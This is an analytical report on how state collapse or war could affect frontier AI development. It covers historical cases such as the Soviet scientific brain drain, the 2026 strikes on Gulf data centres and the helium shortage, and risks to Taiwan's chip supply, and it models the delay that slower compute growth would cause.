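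The grants had a larger long-term effect outside Moscow, where $500 bought more and there were fewer other jobs and funders. In Moscow, they seem to have reduced emigration. The estimated reduction of 32 percentage points is too large to take literally, since only about 10% of the scientists just below the cutoff who kept publishing moved abroad. A second grant, of $1,000, went to the teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. These team leaders published 8.3% more than similar scientists but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. The grant may have kept them productive long enough to get jobs abroad.

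### Depending on one donor

The $500 grants cost about $14 million in total, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in an average day. With that money, one donor strongly influenced which Soviet scientists could continue their research. His foundation's rule excluded young researchers with few papers, engineers who did no basic research, and weapons scientists whose work was too secret to publish. It also accepted some scientists and rejected others with nearly identical records because of the year a paper came out.

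The rule had advantages. The Soviet state had funded institutes through block grants, which made scientists dependent on their directors. Soros's grants went straight to individuals, who could check for themselves whether they qualified. A slower, more careful selection might have reached some scientists after they had already left science.

Scientists whom Soros turned down could later apply to other foreign donors, including the American, European and Japanese governments. A former head of Russia's main research fund estimated that foreigners paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995. Foreign sources still provided almost 17% of all Russian research spending in 1999, according to *Science in the New Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Foreign donors also encouraged Russia to award some grants by competition and expert review, although most state money still went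 to institutes as before.

A billionaire who rescued a frontier AI developer would have more discretion than Soros did. Few people could afford such a rescue, so researchers whom the donor rejected might find nobody else to pay for their computing power. The donor could also choose the developer's managers and research, whereas Soros paid thousands of people who worked for somebody else.

### How knowledge moved abroad

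Mathematics is the best-studied example of knowledge leaving the former Soviet Union. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were fewer than 3% of the total, but before 1992 they had published an average of ten more papers each than the mathematicians who stayed.

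American publishers had translated Soviet journals since 1949, but American mathematicians seldom cited them. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even papers from before the collapse received 40% more of these citations than expected from the earlier trend. Direct contact with Soviet mathematicians had made the old work easier to find and understand. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, got help from a Soviet visitor with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

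American mathematics grew by less than the Soviet émigrés contributed. University posts and journal pages were limited, and Americans who worked in the same fields as the émigrés published less. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so the émigrés partly replaced American researchers.

Western governments were more worried about weapons scientists, who might sell their skills to hostile states. In February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* reports that a man at the institute said nobody had left and that talk of a "brain drain" was giving people the idea of leaving. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Experts*, American laboratory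 scientists thought it more important to keep the institutes stable so that their nuclear materials stayed safe.

Baker's visit led to the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The centre spent more than $860 million on projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. That is about $12,000 per participant. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that Russia, by then richer, regarded the centre as obsolete, and that officials were negotiating to close its Moscow headquarters.

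Western money may have discouraged scientists from working for hostile states. In a survey of more than 600 Russian scientists, 12% of those with Western grants said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those without. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* notes that the atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who mattered most. Scientists who won grants may also have already had better prospects at home. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) found that few weapons scientists had sold secrets, but tens of thousands had left to become traders and handymen.

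### The German scientists of 1945

Soviet scientists could mostly choose whether to leave and where to go, but German scientists had much less choice after their state collapsed in 1945, because the victors competed to take them. The United States eventually brought over about 1,600 German specialists under Operation Paperclip, including Wernher von Braun and more than 100 colleagues who had built the V-2 rocket. The US Army also removed parts for about 100 rockets and several tons of technical documents, with much of this material coming from an area it was about to hand over to Soviet forces.

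The Soviet Union captured fewer of the leading rocket engineers than the United States did, but it took over what remained of the factories. In October 1946 its troops put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains to the east, many with only a few hours' warning. Soviet engineers flew a Soviet-built copy of the V-2 in 1948. The Soviet authorities kept most of the Germans apart from their main projects and sent them home during the 1950s. Von Braun's team stayed together in the United States and later led the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

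The Americans gained so much because they took a working team along with its hardware and documents. Departures can also hurt the people left behind, especially those who are still learning. Borjas and Doran cite Fabian Waldinger's research on leading scientists who left Nazi Germany in the 1930s, which found that the scientists' doctoral students did worse after the departures but the scientists' colleagues did not.

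### Why the Russian weapons laboratories survived

The nuclear weapons laboratories stayed open but came close to breakdown. In February 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered special salaries for scientists at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had built the first Soviet bomb. In June 1995 a member of parliament complained that nobody had carried out the order. The laboratory had received half its authorised funding and could not pay May's wages, according to the National Security Archive's *Government Telegram*. From June 1996 many staff at Chelyabinsk-70 went unpaid, according to Physics Today (1997), and the laboratory's director killed himself that October.

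Giving a research programme priority protects it only if the state can enforce that priority. Yeltsin's order failed because the Russian treasury was short of money and the finance ministry apparently ignored him. The Manhattan Project's priority ratings had succeeded in a country whose factories had the materials and obeyed the War Production Board.

The laboratories survived partly because Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads and needed people to maintain them, but they could do much less work than before. *Downsizing Russia's Nuclear Warhead Production Infrastructure* (Bukharin, 2001) reports that warhead production fell to a twelfth of its Cold War level and that by March 2000 Chelyabinsk-70 was not developing any new designs. The staff preserved existing weapons and skills on a budget that could not have paid for a new generation of warheads.

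Both laboratories were in closed cities, which had few other employers and which outsiders needed permission to enter. Bukharin found that weapons institutes in open cities lost up to two thirds of their staff, while those in closed cities lost fewer. A 1992 law also let closed cities keep the taxes collected there, according to Kudrik (1998).

Isolation alone did not keep an institute's staff in place. The biological weapons institute at Obolensk, a purpose-built research town near Moscow, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Russia had officially given up biological weapons, so it had less reason to keep the institute going. The nuclear laboratories, by contrast, were paying their staff on time again by autumn 1999. The one at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, is still operating, according to the Nuclear Threat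 Initiative's *All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Experimental Physics (VNIIEF)*.

### Who would hold a failed state's data centres

If a country with frontier AI developers collapsed, its data centres would at first stay where they were. Whoever held the buildings would control the chips, perhaps a regional government, an army unit or the local power company.

After 1991, the successor states took years to settle who would keep some of the Soviet Union's most valuable equipment. The National Security Archive (2016) counts 3,429 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus when the Soviet Union ended, though Moscow kept the launch codes. The last warheads went to Russia in 1996, after long negotiations. The main Soviet space launch site, Baikonur, was in Kazakhstan and too big to move, so Russia has rented it since 1994.

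Possession and control of a data centre could be split in a similar way. Whoever seized the building might lack the passwords to use an encrypted model stored there. But they could probably erase the machines and install other software, so passwords would protect the model better than they would protect the chips. They would still need skilled operators, spare parts and reliable power.

Moving the chips would be possible but would not be enough to restart the work. A typical server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes and fill about 80 large lorries. They would then need a building with cooling and at least 130 megawatts of electricity. If no spare site of that size existed, the chips could sit in boxes for the year or two it takes to build one.

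### Copying the models and moving the staff

Trained models would be much easier to save than hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers that serve customers in several countries may already have copies abroad. Anyone who copied an unencrypted model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold it in memory, but many companies and universities have enough.

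Several governments and companies could each obtain the same model, whereas von Braun could work for only one country at a time. A collapse could therefore spread existing AI capabilities more widely while leaving fewer organisations able to build better ones. Training code can also be copied, but some of the knowledge of why earlier training runs failed is in the staff's heads. As with the Soviet mathematics papers, the files would be most useful to someone who could also hire the people who wrote them.

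Leading AI researchers would probably find work abroad more easily than most Soviet scientists did, because rival developers already compete for them. The technicians who keep a particular data centre running might get fewer offers. If new employers didn't have enough compute for the researchers they hired, the newcomers would have to share chips with existing staff, much as Soviet and American mathematicians competed for a limited number of university posts.

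### What would stop without grid power

The largest data centres could not run for long on backup generators. A site that draws 1,000 megawatts would burn about 6.5 million litres of diesel a day, more than 200 tanker lorries' worth. A power plant on site would help only while its fuel kept arriving. If the grid failed, frontier training there would stop almost at once. The developer would lose only the work done since the last saved copy of the model.

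Smaller uses of AI could continue. One server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply. A cluster of a thousand H100s, which could train a useful model over several months, would need about 11,000 litres of diesel a day. An army or a rich company might get that much fuel, but would have other uses for it.

A collapsing state does not always lose its power grid. Armenian households had electricity for only an hour or two a day in the early 1990s, but most of Russia's grid kept working. Bukharin notes that Russia kept three plutonium reactors running after it no longer wanted the plutonium for weapons, because nearby towns depended on them for heat and electricity. A data centre would compete with homes and hospitals for scarce power, and would have a weaker claim to it.

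### A halt in one country or in the world

The world's total research spending changed little during Russia's collapse. Between 1990 and 1992, Russian spending fell by $19.8 billion while spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by $19.5 billion, according to Science & Engineering Indicators. The total would probably have grown if Russia had kept up its spending.

If China collapsed, frontier AI development could stop there but continue almost as before in the United States, which has far more compute. American developers might slow down a little if they no longer feared a Chinese lead. American research spending dipped in 1993, possibly in part because the Cold War had ended.

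A collapse in the United States would be much more damaging, since about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone there. If the other 28% was abroad at the end of 2025, it came to about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, or three times what OpenAI was using. That would be enough for several developers to keep training models, if they could get access to it. Much of it belongs to American companies, so the countries hosting it would have to decide whether those companies still controlled it. Chinese developers would also still have their own chips and staff. AI development worldwide would therefore be more likely to slow than to stop.

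A collapse of the United States would probably harm the rest of the world more than the Soviet collapse did. The Soviet economy had few links with the West, so other countries could lose it as a trading partner without a financial crisis. AI developers everywhere depend on American customers, investors and chip designers. If the United States collapsed, a developer in London or Tokyo might still have its chips and researchers but lose the income that paid for them.

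## How war damages chip supply, power and data centres

A war outside the United States could slow down American AI developers. Nearly all of their chips come from factories in Taiwan, which need European machines, as well as gases and fuel that arrive by sea. The chips also need memory, most of it from South Korea. Fighting near any of these places could delay new chips, and missiles or power cuts could disable chips already in data centres.

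During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes disabled several data centres. The closure of the Persian Gulf also cut off about a third of the world's helium, which is essential for making chips.

### From design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia or Google design an AI chip as a set of files, which they send to a manufacturer, usually TSMC. War can do little to stop this step, because the engineers can work anywhere that has computers and the files are easy to copy.

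TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest details it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. If a war in Europe stopped ASML's deliveries, new factories would be affected first, since the existing machines would keep working. But those machines need expert maintenance. ASML has teams working next to TSMC's factories, according to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an interview from about 2022 with two semiconductor specialists. If those teams went home, TSMC might struggle to maintain its output.

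An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply it with data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory in South Korea, within range of North Korean missiles. The American company Micron makes most of the rest. Demand from AI data centres had made memory scarce before the Iran war, so other factories could not easily replace Korean output. Packaging plants, many of them in Taiwan, join the memory to the processor. A war in Korea could therefore delay production of finished AI chips even if TSMC was working normally.

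A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories. The factories need uninterrupted electricity and steady deliveries of wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and rare gases. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its stocks of liquefied natural gas would last about two weeks at most. Finished chips are light enough to fly out, but fuel has to come by ship. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, note that commercial shippers and their insurers tend to avoid an area as soon as the first missile is fired. Some did so in August 2022, when China held military exercises around the island.

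Once the chips are in a data centre, they depend on local power and cooling, and their distance from Taiwan no longer matters.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Several news organisations reported that American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets. Nobody outside the military knows whether the strikes affected that work.

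AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that back each other up. Keeping copies in two zones protects a customer from an accidental fire, which seldom destroys two sites on the same day, but an enemy can deliberately hit both. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks had outages, and Careem, a popular app for taxis and food delivery, stopped working. Some customers could not legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

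Six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain, where the whole region was in effect offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most customers had by then restarted elsewhere from backups. Early reports had described damage to one zone in Bahrain, but AWS now said the damage affected several and exceeded what its backup systems could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS promised an update in the coming months but gave no date for reopening.

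A frontier developer that kept copies of its models in other countries would still have the models after such an attack, but it would lose the chips. If the attack destroyed its main data centre, the developer would need to find another with tens of thousands of chips available, and its competitors would probably be using most data centres of that size.

The world's total compute is much harder to destroy. Each site that Epoch AI tracks holds roughly half a percent of it on average. Destroying five average sites would cripple some of their users but remove less than 3% of the world's compute. But the largest sites hold far more, and an attacker would presumably start with those.

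Iran was hitting its neighbours, but hitting data centres in Indiana or Tennessee would take long-range missiles, and a country that fired them at the United States would risk a nuclear war. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more likely in the United States, and the power grid may be an easier target than the data centres. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations since 2022, and by 2024 Ukraine had lost more than half of its generating capacity to bombing and occupation. A country that had lost that much would have little electricity to spare for training AI models. Recovery could also be slow, since large transformers often take two years or more to replace.

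Data centres are hard to defend because much of their essential equipment is outdoors. An attacker can take one offline by destroying the chillers or generators, without touching the chips. One former White House official suggested that sites in the Gulf might need missile defences. Another option is to build underground. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, cites an estimate of more than $2,000 per square foot for a hardened bunker in the United States, twice the price of an ordinary data centre. Construction would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. The estimate comes from a man who sells bunkers and has an interest in making them sound practical.

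The extra construction cost might be acceptable, because the chips in a large AI data centre cost far more than the building. The delay is more serious, because AI hardware ages quickly. A bunker would still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface. Even so, the Emirates were considering underground data centres by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

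The strikes had no visible effect on frontier AI development, which mostly happens elsewhere. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mainly on new infrastructure. The greater risk is to future projects in the Gulf, such as Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which its backers intend to be the largest AI site outside the United States.

### The helium shortage

Helium cools silicon wafers and EUV machines, carries reactive chemicals into production chambers and helps engineers find tiny leaks. It has no affordable substitute. Neon could do some of the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

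Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, as a by-product of natural gas. Iranian strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The world lost about a third of its helium supply within days.

Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported that helium prices had risen by 40–100% and that chipmakers could store only about six weeks' supply. Suppliers normally have to deliver liquid helium within 45 days because it slowly warms up and escapes. About 200 of the special containers used to carry it were stuck near the Strait of Hormuz. Some analysts thought Qatar would need five years to regain its lost capacity. At the end of March, heise's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* relayed warnings that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could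 have trouble keeping production lines running.

The countries that make AI chips looked especially exposed. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier.

By late April some economists were less worried. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted no severe disruption and a continuing AI investment boom. In May, ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson's *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on chip industry sales or production. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected its extra costs to reduce its profit margin by only about half a percentage point.

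Qatar's helium supply did not return, and other governments began to protect their own. Russia restricted helium exports in April. China temporarily banned its own helium exports on 10 July, which suggested that it expected a long shortage, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, as DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports.

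The United States, the world's largest helium producer, filled much of the gap. By July it was the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In October the Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. The country no longer had a national stockpile to draw on, because the government had finished selling its helium reserve in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

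In early November, about 30% of world supply was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist, told Marketplace she had not heard of any chip plant shutting down. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries.

### Why the chip factories kept running

Forecasters in March were right that Qatar would be out of the helium market for a long time, but they underestimated how well chipmakers could manage without it, partly because chipmakers recycle helium. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses on site. A factory that uses 100 units a week and recovers 80 has to buy 20. If it improves its equipment and recovers 90, it has to buy only 10. Halving its purchases in this way more than makes up for losing a third of its purchased supply.

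Chipmakers could also pay more than other customers, such as hospitals and balloon sellers. Helium is a small part of the cost of an AI chip, so a manufacturer would rather pay double for it than leave an expensive factory idle. Gas suppliers tend to put chipmakers first when they ration helium.

Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics said that a shortage could force manufacturers to favour AI chips, which have higher profit margins, over consumer electronics. heise made a similar prediction. If they are right, chipmakers would cut supply for phones and games consoles before they cut Nvidia's, so AI would avoid the first effects of a shortage.

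The 2026 shortage did not really test this prediction, since no large chipmaker is known to have run out of helium. AI chip output grew that year, judging by Broadcom's shipments and Nvidia's revenue, but demand was so strong that manufacturers would probably have favoured AI chips even without a shortage. The fall in AI shares that autumn had more to do with interest rates, the American elections and doubts about spending than with helium.

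Helium may also be unusually easy to replace in a war, because several countries produce it and, once purified, gas from Wyoming works as well as gas from Qatar. TSMC's advanced processors have no such substitute. Oxford Economics also warned that a long war puts many materials at risk at once, and that a single missing material can stop a production line.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the CFR, an American foreign-policy institute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, write that Taiwan produces virtually all of the chips developers need to train and run leading AI models. Samsung can make very advanced chips in South Korea but produces fewer of them.

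TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, which began making advanced chips for customers in early 2025, including the type used in Nvidia's processors. The company has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, packaging plants and a research centre in the United States. But as of August 2025, even chips made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

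China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and President Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. He may still decide not to attack, because China's economy is fragile and its army has little recent combat experience. The forecasting essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, but calls the first figure a bit high.

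China has milder options than invading Taiwan. Its coastguard could stop ships for "customs inspections", or its navy could enforce a full blockade. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports an estimate that a blockade would reduce world output by 2.8% in the first year, China's by about 7% and Taiwan's by almost 40%. A loss on that scale would probably cause a financial crash, so AI developers could lose their investors and their chip supply in the same month.

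If the blockade ended quickly, the factories could restart. War damage would take much longer to repair.

### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years, largely because they describe different losses.

| Estimate | What would have to recover | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Other firms catch up with TSMC | Rival chipmakers can keep working |
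| 2–3 years at least | New production lines replace Taiwanese ones | Governments speed up construction |
| 3 years | Apple can make new iPhones again | A missile hits Taiwan's main science park |
| 5 years | Production lines, suppliers and skilled staff | Each has to be replaced outside Taiwan |
| 10 years or more | Manufacturing expertise | Taiwan's engineers are unavailable |
| About 15 years | World chip output, after falling to the level of the early 2000s | War or an embargo destroys Taiwan's chip industry |

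The shortest estimate, 20 months, comes from a report cited in the forecasting essay. Rivals could catch up with TSMC's technology in that time and still make fewer chips, so AI developers would probably wait longer to get as many chips as before. Even upgrading an existing factory takes about two years.

Collins and Erickson give both estimates, two to three years and five years, and consider five more realistic. A new factory needs suppliers of pure chemicals and gases, who may have to build their own plants. It also needs staff who can replace Taiwan's skilled workers.

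Tom's Hardware attributes the iPhone estimate to a Taiwanese researcher. TSMC has six major factories in the Hsinchu Science Park, and a single missile is unlikely to destroy them all, so three years seems pessimistic for one strike, though more plausible after a sustained attack.

The two longest estimates come from ChinaTalk and assume the loss of engineers as well as factories. A factory makes money only if a high proportion of its chips work, and TSMC's engineers have learned how to achieve this through long experience. Eric Breckenfeld, then at an American semiconductor trade group, thought that without these engineers the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind, even if it had new factories after three years. Those factories would cost trillions of dollars.

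The 15-year forecast now looks too pessimistic. It dates from before the Arizona factory opened, and TSMC has since trained some staff outside Taiwan. It also covers the whole chip industry, whereas AI developers could outbid most other buyers for the remaining output. Large-scale production could more plausibly resume elsewhere in three to five years if many of Taiwan's engineers escaped, though it could take a decade if most were killed or trapped. Governments preparing for an invasion might therefore gain more from a plan to evacuate engineers than from another half-built factory.

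### Whether the United States or China would lose more

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones. The American lead in AI depends largely on Taiwanese chips, while US export controls already prevent China from buying the best ones. A halt in production would therefore give Chinese developers time to catch up. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear that this could make China more tempted to attack, although they expect its political claim to the island to matter more.

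The forecasting essay tentatively argues the opposite. China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop all chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. American developers would still have TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel could make. But China's factories would probably keep running unless they were bombed, so the balance would depend on which country could increase its own production faster.

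The United States already has more AI chips than China. If the United States held 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and China held 10%, the United States would have 14.4 million and China 2 million. Suppose neither received any more from Taiwan and 9% of their chips failed each year. After three years, the United States would have 10.9 million and China 1.5 million. Allowing for failures among its new chips, China would have to make about 3.4 million H100-equivalents a year to match the United States by then, roughly a quarter of what the whole world bought in 2025. This assumes no new American production, which would raise the number China needed.

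The United States would therefore lose more future chips than China in a war, but it would probably still have more compute for at least several years. China could narrow the gap without closing it. This conclusion would no longer hold if the fighting spread to American data centres or Chinese chip factories.

China might hope to capture TSMC's factories intact. Collins and Erickson describe a scenario in which it surrounds Taiwan, threatens massive force and takes over the company without a battle. China would then control almost the entire supply of the most advanced chips and could decide which foreign developers received them.

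The ChinaTalk guests doubted that China could take over TSMC and keep it running. They expected many Taiwanese engineers to refuse to work for an occupier, and they did not think ASML would keep sending its staff. Without both groups, output would soon fall. This is a good reason to think China could not run TSMC at full strength for long, but it might not need to. The forecasting essay points out that China could use a blockade to bargain for better access to Taiwanese chips or looser export controls, which would help its developers while the factories stayed under Taiwanese control.

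### An installed base that gets no new chips

If Taiwan stopped producing, Breckenfeld said, "you only have the chips you already have." How quickly these would disappear depends on the yearly loss rate. If a fraction d of the chips fails each year, a stock of S chips shrinks after t years to:

chips left = S × (1 − d)^t

At a loss rate of 9%, for example, 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75, so about three quarters would remain after three years.

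Estimates of chip loss rates vary widely. The academic cluster that Zeoli cites replaced 0.82% of its H100s a year. In the worst-placed part of the Titan supercomputer, 60% of the chips survived six years, a loss of about 8.2% a year. Meta recorded 220 faults in processors or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9% a year, but some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair.

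| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82% | H100s in an academic cluster | 98% | 96% |
| 8.2% | Worst-placed chips in Titan | 77% | 65% |
| 9% | Faults while Meta trained Llama 3 | 75% | 62% |
| 21.5% | IBM's lowest monthly failure rate, with no repairs | 48% | 30% |

The last row is a deliberately harsh case. IBM saw hardware failures of at least 2% a month, and the calculation assumes that none could be repaired. In practice, technicians would take working parts from broken servers to repair others. But many spare parts also come from Asia, so the real loss rate in a Taiwan war could well be higher than in peacetime.

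Chip failures would still matter much less than lost chip production. The next table starts with 20 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 9% of them fail each year.

| Supply of new chips | World stock after 3 years (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 million |
| 13 million a year, as in 2025 | 51 million |
| Growing 2.5-fold a year from the 2025 level | About 320 million |

The last figure extends the recent trend, which shortages of money or electricity might stop even in peacetime. The middle figure requires no growth in chip sales. Measured against the middle figure, the world would be short about 36 million H100-equivalents after three years, only 5 million of them because the original chips had failed. Careful maintenance could save some of those 5 million but would not reduce the rest of the shortfall.

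The remaining 15 million H100-equivalents would be roughly what the world had in the autumn of 2025, when developers were already training very capable models. The largest developers might not lose any compute at first. The five biggest in the United States used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they outbid other users for half of the surviving chips, they would have about 7.5 million, nearly a quarter more than before. Everybody else would have 7.5 million instead of almost 14 million.

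## How much delay a loss of computing power would cause

A shortage of chips would slow AI development less than proportionally, because developers also learn to train better models on the hardware they have. But they learn this by running experiments, which also require chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in a short mathematical model that estimates how many years of delay slower growth in compute would cause.

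Their measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time people need for it, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

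### From compute to time horizon

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues link the two trends.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Time horizon at 50% success |
| C | Training compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a model |
| E | Experimental compute, the operations used to test new ideas |
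| R | Total research compute, C + E |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half the compute for an equally good model |
| γ | The percentage rise in Y when A × C rises by 1% |
| λ | How strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better algorithms |
| β | How quickly better algorithms become harder to find |

Growth rates in the model are logarithmic. If compute used to quadruple every year, halving its growth means that it doubles every year.

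The time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Efficiency improves through experiments:

growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here k is a constant. More experimental compute makes A grow faster, while a high A makes it grow more slowly, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The horizon then grows with both factors:

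growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

For A to keep growing at a constant rate, E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means that:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as R, so:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R

If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which means that doubling research compute eventually lengthens the horizon by about 85%. The larger training run alone would lengthen it by 37%, and the rest comes from better algorithms found by running more experiments.

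### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Any two quantities that grow steadily for six years will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for separate evidence in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but are trained in nearly the same way, so A is constant and differences in Y should come from C. If γ is constant too, each family's models should fall on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the lines should have the same slope.

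With a single slope for all 30 data points, training compute explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. Correcting for Llama's larger models, which Meta had trained on no more text than the smaller ones, raised this to 95%. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The lines also flatten slightly at the top, which could mean extra compute helps large models less. When they allowed for this, the projected delay from a slowdown grew from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

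### The delay from slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, under which its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If compute kept growing at the old rate, AI models would complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years rather than four, because models reach that level later and more of the progress would have to happen during the slowdown.

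OpenAI would still be adding compute every year in that projection, so it describes a slowdown without any disaster. For a temporary shock, the model has a simple consequence:

delay = length of the slowdown × (1 − new compute growth ÷ old compute growth)

If compute growth halves for three years and then returns to its old rate, the delay is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 years. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would normally double about five times in three years, but in the slowdown it doubles only about two and a half times. The remaining doublings take another 18 months at the old rate.

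The delay would also be 18 months if horizons had been doubling every four months. At the end of the three years, however, the horizon would be about one twenty-third of what it would have been without the slowdown, compared with one sixth at the slower doubling rate.

### When compute stops growing or shrinks

If compute doesn't grow for two years, the same formula gives a delay of two years, which implies no progress in that time. But researchers can still run experiments on the chips they have, and A keeps rising as long as E is above zero. The formula assumes a steady state in which A grows in proportion to E. Whitfill and colleagues note that A settles into this pattern within months, but only while compute is growing fast.

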